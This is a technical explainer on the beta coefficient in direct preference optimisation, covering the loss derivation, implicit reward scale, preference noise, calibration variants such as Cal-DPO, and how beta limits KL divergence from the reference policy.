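# The beta parameter in direct preference optimisation: reward scale, distance from the reference policy, and overoptimisation

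## How DPO learns from preference pairs and where beta enters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's choices between responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO instead minimises one classification loss on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss has a single coefficient, beta (β), which the user fixes before training. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that people took until about autumn 2023, some months after the paper came out, to find data and settings that made DPO work.

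### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one of which an annotator (a person or another model) preferred. The preferred response is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, for "win" and "lose". The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a long response, this probability is a product of many numbers below one, so the formulas use its logarithm, measured in nats (one nat is a factor of $e$, about 2.7).

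DPO measures all change in the model against a fixed model called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it learned to imitate good example responses, and DPO training starts from a copy of it. Ideally, the responses in the preference pairs also come from the reference policy, but this is seldom possible with public datasets. Where no suitable fine-tuned model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on only the preferred responses, to narrow the gap between the reference policy and whatever model had generated the data.

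To learn from the pairs, DPO needs some account of how annotators choose. It borrows one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

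If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation depends on this.

The formula fixes the unit of reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) writes the same model with the reward difference divided by a positive constant, the preference noise scale. The larger this constant, the larger the reward difference must be before annotators reliably choose the better response. Standard DPO sets it to one. The paper calls this constant β, but it is not the β of DPO. The Bradley-Terry model also makes a substantive assumption about annotators. It cannot represent, for example, a population that mostly prefers A to B, B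 to C, and C to A.

### From the regularised objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn reward without straying far from the reference policy. The measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw responses from the trained policy, take the log of each response's probability under the trained policy over its probability under the reference policy, and average:

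$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Reverse KL is zero when the trained and reference policies agree and positive otherwise. At 10 nats, a typical sample from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Forward KL is the average, over the reference policy's samples, of the log of the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. The two can differ considerably because they average over responses from different policies.

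The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weight λ is the KL coefficient, the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was learned from, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Beta first appears here, as their symbol for this weight, and standard DPO uses the same value in its final loss. The
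 steps that follow therefore write β in place of λ.

**The closed-form optimum.** Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. That expression is nearly a KL divergence between π and the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. What stands in the way is that the reweighted probabilities do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum,

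$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs this at the cost of an extra term, $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Beta now divides the reward inside an exponential. The formula was known for years before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response to the prompt.

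**The inversion.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here beta is a multiplier. The first term is called the implicit reward because one can compute it for any policy without training a reward model. The second term is an unknown constant for each prompt.

**The cancellation.** Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The sum that nobody could compute drops out. Only the difference between two log-ratios remains, and that difference needs a symbol. For any policy π, let

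$$\Delta = u(y_w) - u(y_l), \qquad \text{where} \quad u(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

**The loss.** The optimal policy predicts that annotators prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. DPO trains the policy itself to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

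In the DPO loss, beta appears inside the logistic function, and there is no explicit KL term. Computing the loss doesn't involve measuring KL divergence or sampling from the policy being trained. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* describes the KL constraint as implicit, imposed through the reference policy's presence in the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality. If the reference policy assigns every response some positive probability, then for any β above zero, each reward function can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, for exactly one policy $\pi$. However, the proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, and the step from the optimum to the loss assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for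 a finite network trained on a finite set of pairs.

### The log-ratio margin and the implicit reward margin

The log-ratio margin Δ is how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. It is measured in nats and does not include beta. Multiplying Δ by beta gives the implicit reward margin, βΔ, and the DPO loss depends only on this product.

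Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, and after some training the policy gives them −38 and −50. The preferred response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 5, so Δ = 7. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.7, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 67%, and the loss is 0.40. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so Δ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for any value of beta.

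The same Δ of 7 would result if the preferred response had lost 1 nat of log-probability and the rejected one 8. Lambert points out that the loss allows this, and shows a run of Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin widens even though the probability of the preferred responses can drift down. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect this decline. Supervised fine-tuning has usually already fitted the reference policy to the preferred responses. The average log-ratio on those responses then approximates minus the forward KL, so it should fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference.

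Notation varies between papers. Some write M for Δ and others write M for βΔ, while Aouad and colleagues use M for the number of comparisons and Δ for a gain in reward. Lambert's Δ is defined for a single response and already includes beta. Whether beta is included matters when reading training logs, because the code that Rafailov and colleagues published reports rewards multiplied by beta. A logged margin of 1 therefore means Δ = 10 at β = 0.1 but Δ = 2 at β = 0.5.

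DPO is a direct alignment algorithm, meaning a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) write the losses of several such algorithms as $g(\beta\Delta)$, with a different convex function $g$ for each. DPO uses $g(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$, while identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $g(z) = (z-1)^2$, which pulls Δ towards the fixed target 1/β. Lambert gives IPO's target as 1/(2β), so the same beta can set two different targets even within one algorithm.

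### The beta values in the original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For summarisation they raised β to 0.5 and kept the other settings the same. They give no reason for the change and say they did not meaningfully tune β on that task, so their results may understate what DPO can do.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) varies beta systematically in only one experiment, using the values 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The task was to continue the opening words of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. It ranked the outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-2-large to create the preference pairs, and later scored the trained policies. DPO achieved a higher true reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, at every level of KL divergence.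 This is good evidence about how efficiently DPO optimises reward, but much weaker evidence about which beta to choose with human data, where labels are noisy and no classifier provides the true reward.

### Overoptimisation, underfitting and the measurement of quality

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimising a learned preference signal lowers true quality. In DPO, that signal is the implicit reward, and the typical symptom is that an outside judge gives the policy's responses lower ratings as the policy moves further from the reference.

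Underfitting means that the policy stays so close to the reference policy that it fails to learn real preferences in the data. Aouad and colleagues describe the corresponding mistake in setting a limit on KL divergence. If the limit grows too slowly with the amount of preference data, the policy improves less than the data could support.

Both definitions refer to true quality, which nobody can observe directly, so experiments need a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. This model labelled the training data for weaker reward models, and the researchers tracked the gold score as the policy's KL divergence grew. Work on DPO more often reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a language model, prefers the trained model's response to a baseline response.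 In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare summaries for 256 held-out prompts, randomising the order of each pair because such judges favour one position. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference in win rate between two betas may be noise.

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with those of human raters. On the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time when the prompt asked for concision, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4's estimate of DPO's win rate depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 47% under a simple prompt, which favoured longer and more repetitive summaries, and 54% under the prompt that asked for concision. Human raters put it at 58%.

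Length is the best-documented bias of this kind. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline responses and also acts as judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. They corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate if both responses were equally long. This correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Papers on DPO report the result as the length-controlled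 AlpacaEval 2 score. It is more informative than the raw win rate when training has made responses longer, as DPO often does, but it corrects only for length bias.

Four preference datasets recur in experiments on beta:

- Anthropic HH, about 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, each ending in two responses and a human's choice between them;
- Reddit TL;DR, human choices between summaries of forum posts;
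- UltraFeedback, responses from many models with ratings by GPT-4;
- HelpSteer3, human preferences that NVIDIA collected over general, technical, coding and multilingual prompts.

### Three roles for one number

In their released code, Rafailov and colleagues describe beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty", which combines more than one idea. Beta converts the log-ratio margin, in nats, into units of implicit reward. It also sets how far the ideal solution lies from the reference policy and multiplies the gradient that each pair contributes to a training step.

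## Beta as the scale of the implicit reward

The log-ratio margin Δ between two responses is measured in nats, and beta converts it into the units of reward used by the Bradley-Terry model. Each nat that training adds to Δ increases the difference in implicit reward by 0.1 at β = 0.1 and by 0.5 at β = 0.5. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026), which extends DPO from single pairs to partial rankings of several responses, describes beta as the number that "sets the score scale".

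### One preference at four values of beta

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B in 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference $z$ must satisfy $\sigma(z) = 0.75$, so $z = \ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Beta plays no part in this step. It enters when DPO expresses the reward difference through the policy's probabilities, because $\beta\Delta = \ln 3$ requires

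$$\Delta = \frac{\ln 3}{\beta}.$$

| β | Δ for a 75% preference (nats) | Δ for a 95% preference (nats) | Growth in the odds of A over B, 75% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 9 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 29 | about 59,000 times |
| 0.01 | 110 | 294 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times |

The last column is $e^{\Delta} = 3^{1/\beta}$, the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing A rather than B. If the reference policy produces the two equally often, then at β = 1 the ideal policy produces A three times as often as B, which matches the annotators' odds. At β = 0.1 it produces A about 59,000 times as often, so a fairly modest majority among annotators becomes near certainty in the policy. Even then, the KL divergence would stay below 0.7 nats if A and B were the only possible responses.

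Because responses are long, small changes in each token's probability can add up to the larger margins. Spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), 110 nats is about 0.28 nats per token, or a factor of about 1.3 in each token's probability.

The 75% target exists only if the annotators' disagreement shows up in the data. If a pair appears many times and annotators choose A in three quarters of the cases, the average loss is $-0.75\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.25\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which has its minimum where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.75$. If the pair appears only once, its loss keeps falling as Δ grows, at any beta. Similar pairs with opposite verdicts may still limit Δ, since one network has to fit them all. Beta determines the preference probability that a given Δ implies, but it doesn't alone determine the Δ at which training stops.

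Inspecting a trained model does not reveal its beta. Any policy π is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the beta in the reward cancels the beta in the formula for the optimal policy. Yamashita and colleagues use this fact to justify the name "implicit reward". It holds for every positive beta, so the same model is optimal for one reward at β = 0.1 and for a reward five times as large at β = 0.5. DPO's inversion from policy to reward, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) restates as a lemma, therefore recovers a reward of the right size only with the beta that generated the policy.

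### Temperature and inverse temperature

Papers call beta both a temperature and an inverse temperature, and both descriptions are right because they refer to different formulas. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) lists β = 0.05 among its DPO settings as the "temperature parameter". Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe beta as the "inverse temperature of a binary classifier".

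Beta is called a temperature by analogy with statistical physics, where the probability of a state with energy $E$ at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. At low temperature, almost all the probability is on the states with the lowest energy. DPO's optimal policy has the same form, with reward in place of negative energy, and reweights the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. Beta divides the reward as temperature divides the energy, so a low beta concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest reward.

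The second usage treats the policy as a classifier that predicts which of two responses an annotator will choose. Its prediction is $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Here beta multiplies the score, so a low beta moves the predictions towards 50%.

The 75% example shows both effects of lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01. If the reward difference stays at 1.10, the ideal policy's preference for A grows from 59,000-fold to 5 × 10⁴⁷-fold. If the policy stays fixed at Δ = 11 instead, the predicted preference for A drops from 75% to 53%. Lee and colleagues describe both effects together in pairs for which training at a lower beta separates the responses more clearly "despite having a softer decision boundary".

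Both of these differ from the sampling temperature that users of language models set, which divides the model's output scores when it generates text and has no effect on training.

### What preferences reveal about the size of a reward

So far the unit of reward has been taken for granted. In the reinforcement-learning objective it is arbitrary. Multiply both the reward and the KL coefficient by a positive number $c$, and the objective becomes

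$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - c\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

which has the same best policy as before. A reward model that scores responses from 0 to 100 needs a λ a hundred times as large as one that gives the same scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "λ = 0.1" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the unit.

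Preference data might seem to fix it, since the Bradley-Terry formula equates a 75% preference with a reward difference of 1.10. But that equation is a convention. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes out the assumption behind it. An annotator judges each response by its reward plus a random error, and chooses the one with the higher total. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale $s$. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, which gives

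$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{s}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the preference noise scale. For the optimal policy, the reward difference equals λΔ. Substituting it gives

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,\Delta\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

Beta equals the KL coefficient only when $s = 1$, as in standard DPO. Kruzhilov obtains the same ratio with normally distributed errors, as in Thurstone's older model of choice, so the result does not require the logistic curve.

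The loss depends on λ and $s$ only through their ratio. A run with λ = 0.1 and $s$ = 1 has the same loss and gradients as a run with λ = 0.2 and $s$ = 2, so it ends with the same model. A sweep over beta therefore can't distinguish noisy annotators from a different unit of reward. Collecting more judgements of each pair would measure the 75% more precisely, but that percentage depends only on the reward difference divided by $s$. Separating the reward difference from $s$ requires a reward whose unit comes from somewhere other than the preferences.

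Suppose such a unit exists, and a developer wants λ = 0.1 in that unit. The annotators are twice as noisy as the standard model assumes, so $s$ = 2 and a 75% preference reflects a true reward difference of 2.2. The developer therefore wants a policy with Δ = 2.2/0.1 = 22. Standard DPO at β = 0.1 treats the same 75% as a reward difference of 1.1, which gives a target of Δ = 11. This is the optimum for λ = 0.2, a KL penalty twice as strong as the developer intended. The correct setting is β = 0.1/2 = 0.05.

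If annotators are noisier, beta must therefore be lower to preserve a chosen trade-off between reward and divergence. The formula assumes enough data to learn the preference probabilities accurately. But a model trained on a limited number of unreliable labels will make errors in estimating these probabilities, which could justify a higher beta.

Annotators can also make errors that no value of $s$ captures. If they sometimes click the wrong button, they pick the worse response with some probability ε however large the reward difference, whereas under the logistic model mistakes become rare as the difference grows. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023 and Kruzhilov includes in a comparison of loss functions, handles these errors by mixing the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one, weighted 1 − ε and ε. At ε = 0.25 the target for every pair is again a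 75% preference, so Δ = 1.10/β. Changing beta therefore changes the target Δ, measured in nats, but not the 75% preference.

At the other extreme, a labeller that always picks the response with the higher reward has a noise scale of zero. One example is the sentiment classifier that ranked film reviews in Rafailov and colleagues' controlled experiment. With $s = 0$, the formula $\beta = \lambda/s$ gives no finite beta for any positive λ. The true reward in that experiment had a known unit, but the unit could not be recovered from the preference labels, which recorded only which reward was larger and not by how much.

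### Comparing runs trained at different betas

DPO software logs some values that include beta and others that do not. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), which studies how the choice of rejected responses affects DPO, distinguishes the two by defining the implicit reward with beta and a separate margin without it.

| Logged quantity | Depends on | Comparable between betas? |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-ranking accuracy | the sign of Δ | yes |
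| Log-ratio margin | Δ | yes |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | the two policies | yes |
| Implicit reward margin | βΔ | only after dividing by β |
| Loss | βΔ | not as a measure of change in the policy |

Pair-ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies both log-ratios by beta before comparing them, but because beta is positive, this doesn't change which is larger, so accuracy can be compared across values of beta. Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a pair with Δ = 0.1 counts as much as one with Δ = 100. A positive Δ shows only that the policy has shifted towards the preferred response relative to the reference, and the policy may still give the rejected response the higher probability.

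KL divergence contains no beta, but it must be measured consistently. Kruzhilov reports it per token, and a figure for whole responses can be hundreds of times larger.

The loss is the easiest of these numbers to misread. A correctly ranked pair with Δ = 10 has a loss of 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.64 at β = 0.01, although the policy has changed by the same amount. A wrongly ranked pair with Δ = −10 has a loss of 1.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.74 at β = 0.01. A small beta brings every loss closer to log 2, the loss when the implicit reward favours neither response. Kruzhilov also reports two runs with nearly identical validation losses whose KL divergences differ by a factor of about three.

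The loss measures how well $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ predicts the recorded choices. Kruzhilov points out that log 2 minus the loss is the log of a likelihood ratio that compares the model's probability for the recorded choice with that of a coin toss. Two runs with equal validation loss predict preferences equally well by this measure, even if one policy has moved much further from the reference than the other.

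An alternative is to evaluate every run with the same beta, whatever beta it trained with. Kruzhilov does this on held-out pairs with β = 1. In one comparison, which used a rescaled version of the DPO loss, the runs trained at β = 0 and β = 0.002 had the lowest loss on this common scale, and the run at β = 0.015 had the highest. The order was reversed on the ordinary validation loss, where β = 0.015 was lowest and β = 0 was at exactly log 2.

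Using a common beta makes the losses comparable, but it also assumes a single conversion from Δ to preference probability. Suppose a policy trained at β = 0.1 has learned a 75% preference for A perfectly, which gives Δ = 11. Evaluated at β = 1, its implied probability of A being preferred is almost 1, and the quarter of annotators who chose B raise its average loss to 2.75, four times that of an untrained model. The common-scale loss is therefore better suited to showing that runs differ than to choosing the best one.

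### Calibrating the implicit reward

Since preferences don't determine the scale of the implicit reward, some researchers have tried to tie it to a true reward, which they call calibration. The word has two other meanings in related work. In *Know When You're Wrong*, a model is calibrated if its confidence in an answer matches its chance of being correct. The paper reports that DPO made this worse in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave good results. For reward models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a calibration check that sorts pairs into ten bins by predicted preference probability and compares each bin's average prediction with how often annotators agreed. The same check can be run on a DPO model, with $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ as the predicted probability. Passing it would show that $\beta\Delta$ matches the true reward difference divided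 by $s$, which still leaves the unit of reward undetermined.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, aim at the reward itself. Their motive is the fall in the probability of preferred responses that the DPO loss allows. Xiao and colleagues call a policy scale-calibrated if $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta$ for every response in the data, and they penalise the squared distance from that target. When the true rewards are unknown, as they usually are, they assign +1/2 to the preferred response and −1/2 to the rejected one. The loss becomes

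$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Beta has disappeared from the preference term, which now treats one nat as one unit of reward, and remains only in the two targets.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.1 to 21.8, while training with Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, Cal-DPO scored 21.7 and DPO 10.5. The gains over DPO were smaller on human preference data. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the preferred summaries in Reddit TL;DR, Cal-DPO won 59.4% of the time and DPO 57.6%. During training, the implicit reward of preferred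 responses rose under Cal-DPO and fell below zero under DPO.

These results show that it helps to stop preferred responses from losing probability, but they are weaker evidence that matching a reward scale helps. Xiao and colleagues typically set β = 0.001, which puts the targets at +500 and −500 nats. No log-probability can exceed zero, so a response to which the reference policy gives a log-probability of −200 can gain at most 200 nats. At the start of training, each squared term has a gradient of 1,000 with respect to its log-ratio, compared with 1/2 for the preference term. Because the targets are so far away, the squared terms mainly push preferred responses up and rejected ones down with a strong, nearly constant force. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a simpler method in the same comparison, adds ordinary likelihood training on the preferred response. It scored 33.1 on GSM8K,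 close to Cal-DPO's 34.9, but was much further behind on IFEval, at 13.3.

Cal-DPO's definition of the target also has a problem, because it omits the last term of the optimal policy's formula, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z(x)$. If half of the reference policy's probability lies on good responses worth +1/2 and half on bad ones worth −1/2, with β = 0.1, Cal-DPO sets a target of +5 nats for the good responses, a 148-fold increase in probability. But the good responses already hold half the probability, so on average they can at most double, a gain of 0.69 nats. The full formula gives 0.69 for the good responses and −9.3 for the bad ones. The gap between good and bad responses is 10 nats with or without the $\log Z(x)$ term. Xiao and colleagues argue that Cal-DPO, DPO and RLHF all reach the same optimal policy given enough data and a large enough model, but for Cal-DPO this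 requires rewards shifted for each prompt so that $\log Z(x) = 0$, which fixed values of ±1/2 do not guarantee.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates the missing term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. For each training prompt, the method samples a fixed number of responses from the reference policy once and stores their rewards. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate for a given beta depends only on how many samples were correct, so a short table covers every case and can be recomputed for a new beta without generating more text. One of the paper's algorithms trains by regression, with a target equal to a multiple of the reward minus this estimate. If the multiple is 1, β = 0.1 and half the samples are correct, the target for a correct answer is 0.069 units of reward. Dividing by beta gives 0.69 nats, which means a correct answer becomes about twice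 as likely as under the reference policy, the most that is possible when correct answers already have half the probability.

This calibration is possible because checking an answer gives a reward with a definite unit, which preference labels lack. In the paper's DPO variant, $\log Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses, as in standard DPO, and the stored samples set a separate effective beta for each prompt.

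## Beta as a limit on distance from the reference policy

Beta also determines how far the optimal policy is from the reference policy, which is why people often call it the strength of the KL penalty. This description would be accurate if training reached the exact optimum, because raising beta would then never move the policy further from the reference. With finite data and a finite network, this guarantee weakens, and in some cases beta does not limit the distance at all.

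### Distance at the exact optimum

The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. For a single prompt, its KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y)] - \log Z(x),$$

and the derivative with respect to beta simplifies to

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y)]}{\beta^3}.$$

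A variance can't be negative, so KL divergence never rises with beta. It stays constant only if every response the policy produces has the same reward.

For example, suppose 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, these are the only two possible responses, and the reference policy produces them equally often.

| β | Δ (nats) | Ideal probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
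| 1 | 1.1 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 99.998% | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 110 | almost 100% | 0.69 |

A policy that always produces A has a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.693, from the reference policy, and a stronger preference for A cannot increase it. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies Δ by ten but leaves the KL divergence almost unchanged. In general, the upper limit is the negative log of the reference policy's probability of the best response. If the reference policy gives that response a log-probability of −40, the KL divergence can reach 40 nats, so with long responses the policy is usually far below the limit.

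At high beta, where the policy stays close to the reference, the KL divergence between them is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$ and the gain in average reward is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward over the reference policy's responses. Doubling beta cuts the divergence to a quarter but only halves the gain. Together, the formulas give a gain of about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the gain grows with the square root of KL divergence. Bai and colleagues observed a similar square-root relationship in RLHF in 2022.

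Beta sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy, but how far the policy moves also depends on the rewards. At β = 0.5, a pair with a 60% preference gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, and a pair with a 95% preference gives 0.67. Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as a relaxed form of a trust region, which is a hard limit on how far the policy may move, with beta as the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. On this view, using the same beta for all prompts may not be the best choice.

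### Changing beta after training

The formula for the optimal policy also relates the optima at different betas to each other. Dividing beta by a positive number α multiplies the exponent $r/\beta$ by α, which raises $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power α. But $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio between the optimal policy at the original beta and the reference policy. Hence

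$$\pi^*_{\beta/\alpha}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Anyone who has the reference policy and the optimum at one beta can therefore work out the optimum at every other beta without knowing the reward. In the 75% example, the optimum at β = 1 favours A by 3 to 1. Squaring that ratio shows that the optimum at β = 0.5 favours A by 9 to 1.

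Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, turn this identity into a way of generating text. For whole responses the mixture is exact, but normalising it requires a sum over every possible response. They approximate it one token at a time. At each step, both models compute their logits, the scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities for the next token, and the method samples from

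$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha\, h_{\text{trained}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Setting α = 0 gives the reference policy, and setting α = 1 gives the trained one. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy and correspond to a lower beta. The mixture is approximate because it is normalised at each token. The exact mixture would also weight each candidate token by how much the two models disagree over the rest of the response.

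To see whether mixing predicts the outcome of retraining, Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts, using policy-gradient reinforcement learning with a beta of 0.1. They then varied α from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to betas from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models for comparison. PaLM 2 judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixed and retrained models agreed closely, even when α was above 1, and by both measures a beta below 0.1 would have been better. In a simpler test that rewarded only length, the mixed and retrained models also produced similar length distributions.

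There is less evidence for DPO. Liu and colleagues applied the method to Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but did not compare the results with DPO models retrained at other betas. When they asked how to make a fake credit card, the mixture gave instructions at α = 0, advised strongly against it at α = 1 and became incoherent at α = 10. This shows that α moves a DPO model along a path away from its reference policy. Whether α = 2 matches DPO at β = 0.05 depends on how close the original run came to its optimum. If training stopped at Δ = 7 when the target was 11, setting α = 2 gives Δ = 14, while the target at β = 0.05 is 22.

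Running two models doubles decoding time and memory, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find promising betas and retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra time and memory by training one model to match the mixed distribution.

### Labels that always agree

All of this assumes that an optimum exists at a finite distance. If every recorded label for a pair favours A, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimises it at any positive beta. Beta still affects how large Δ must be to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires a Δ of 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 9.2 nats at β = 0.5.

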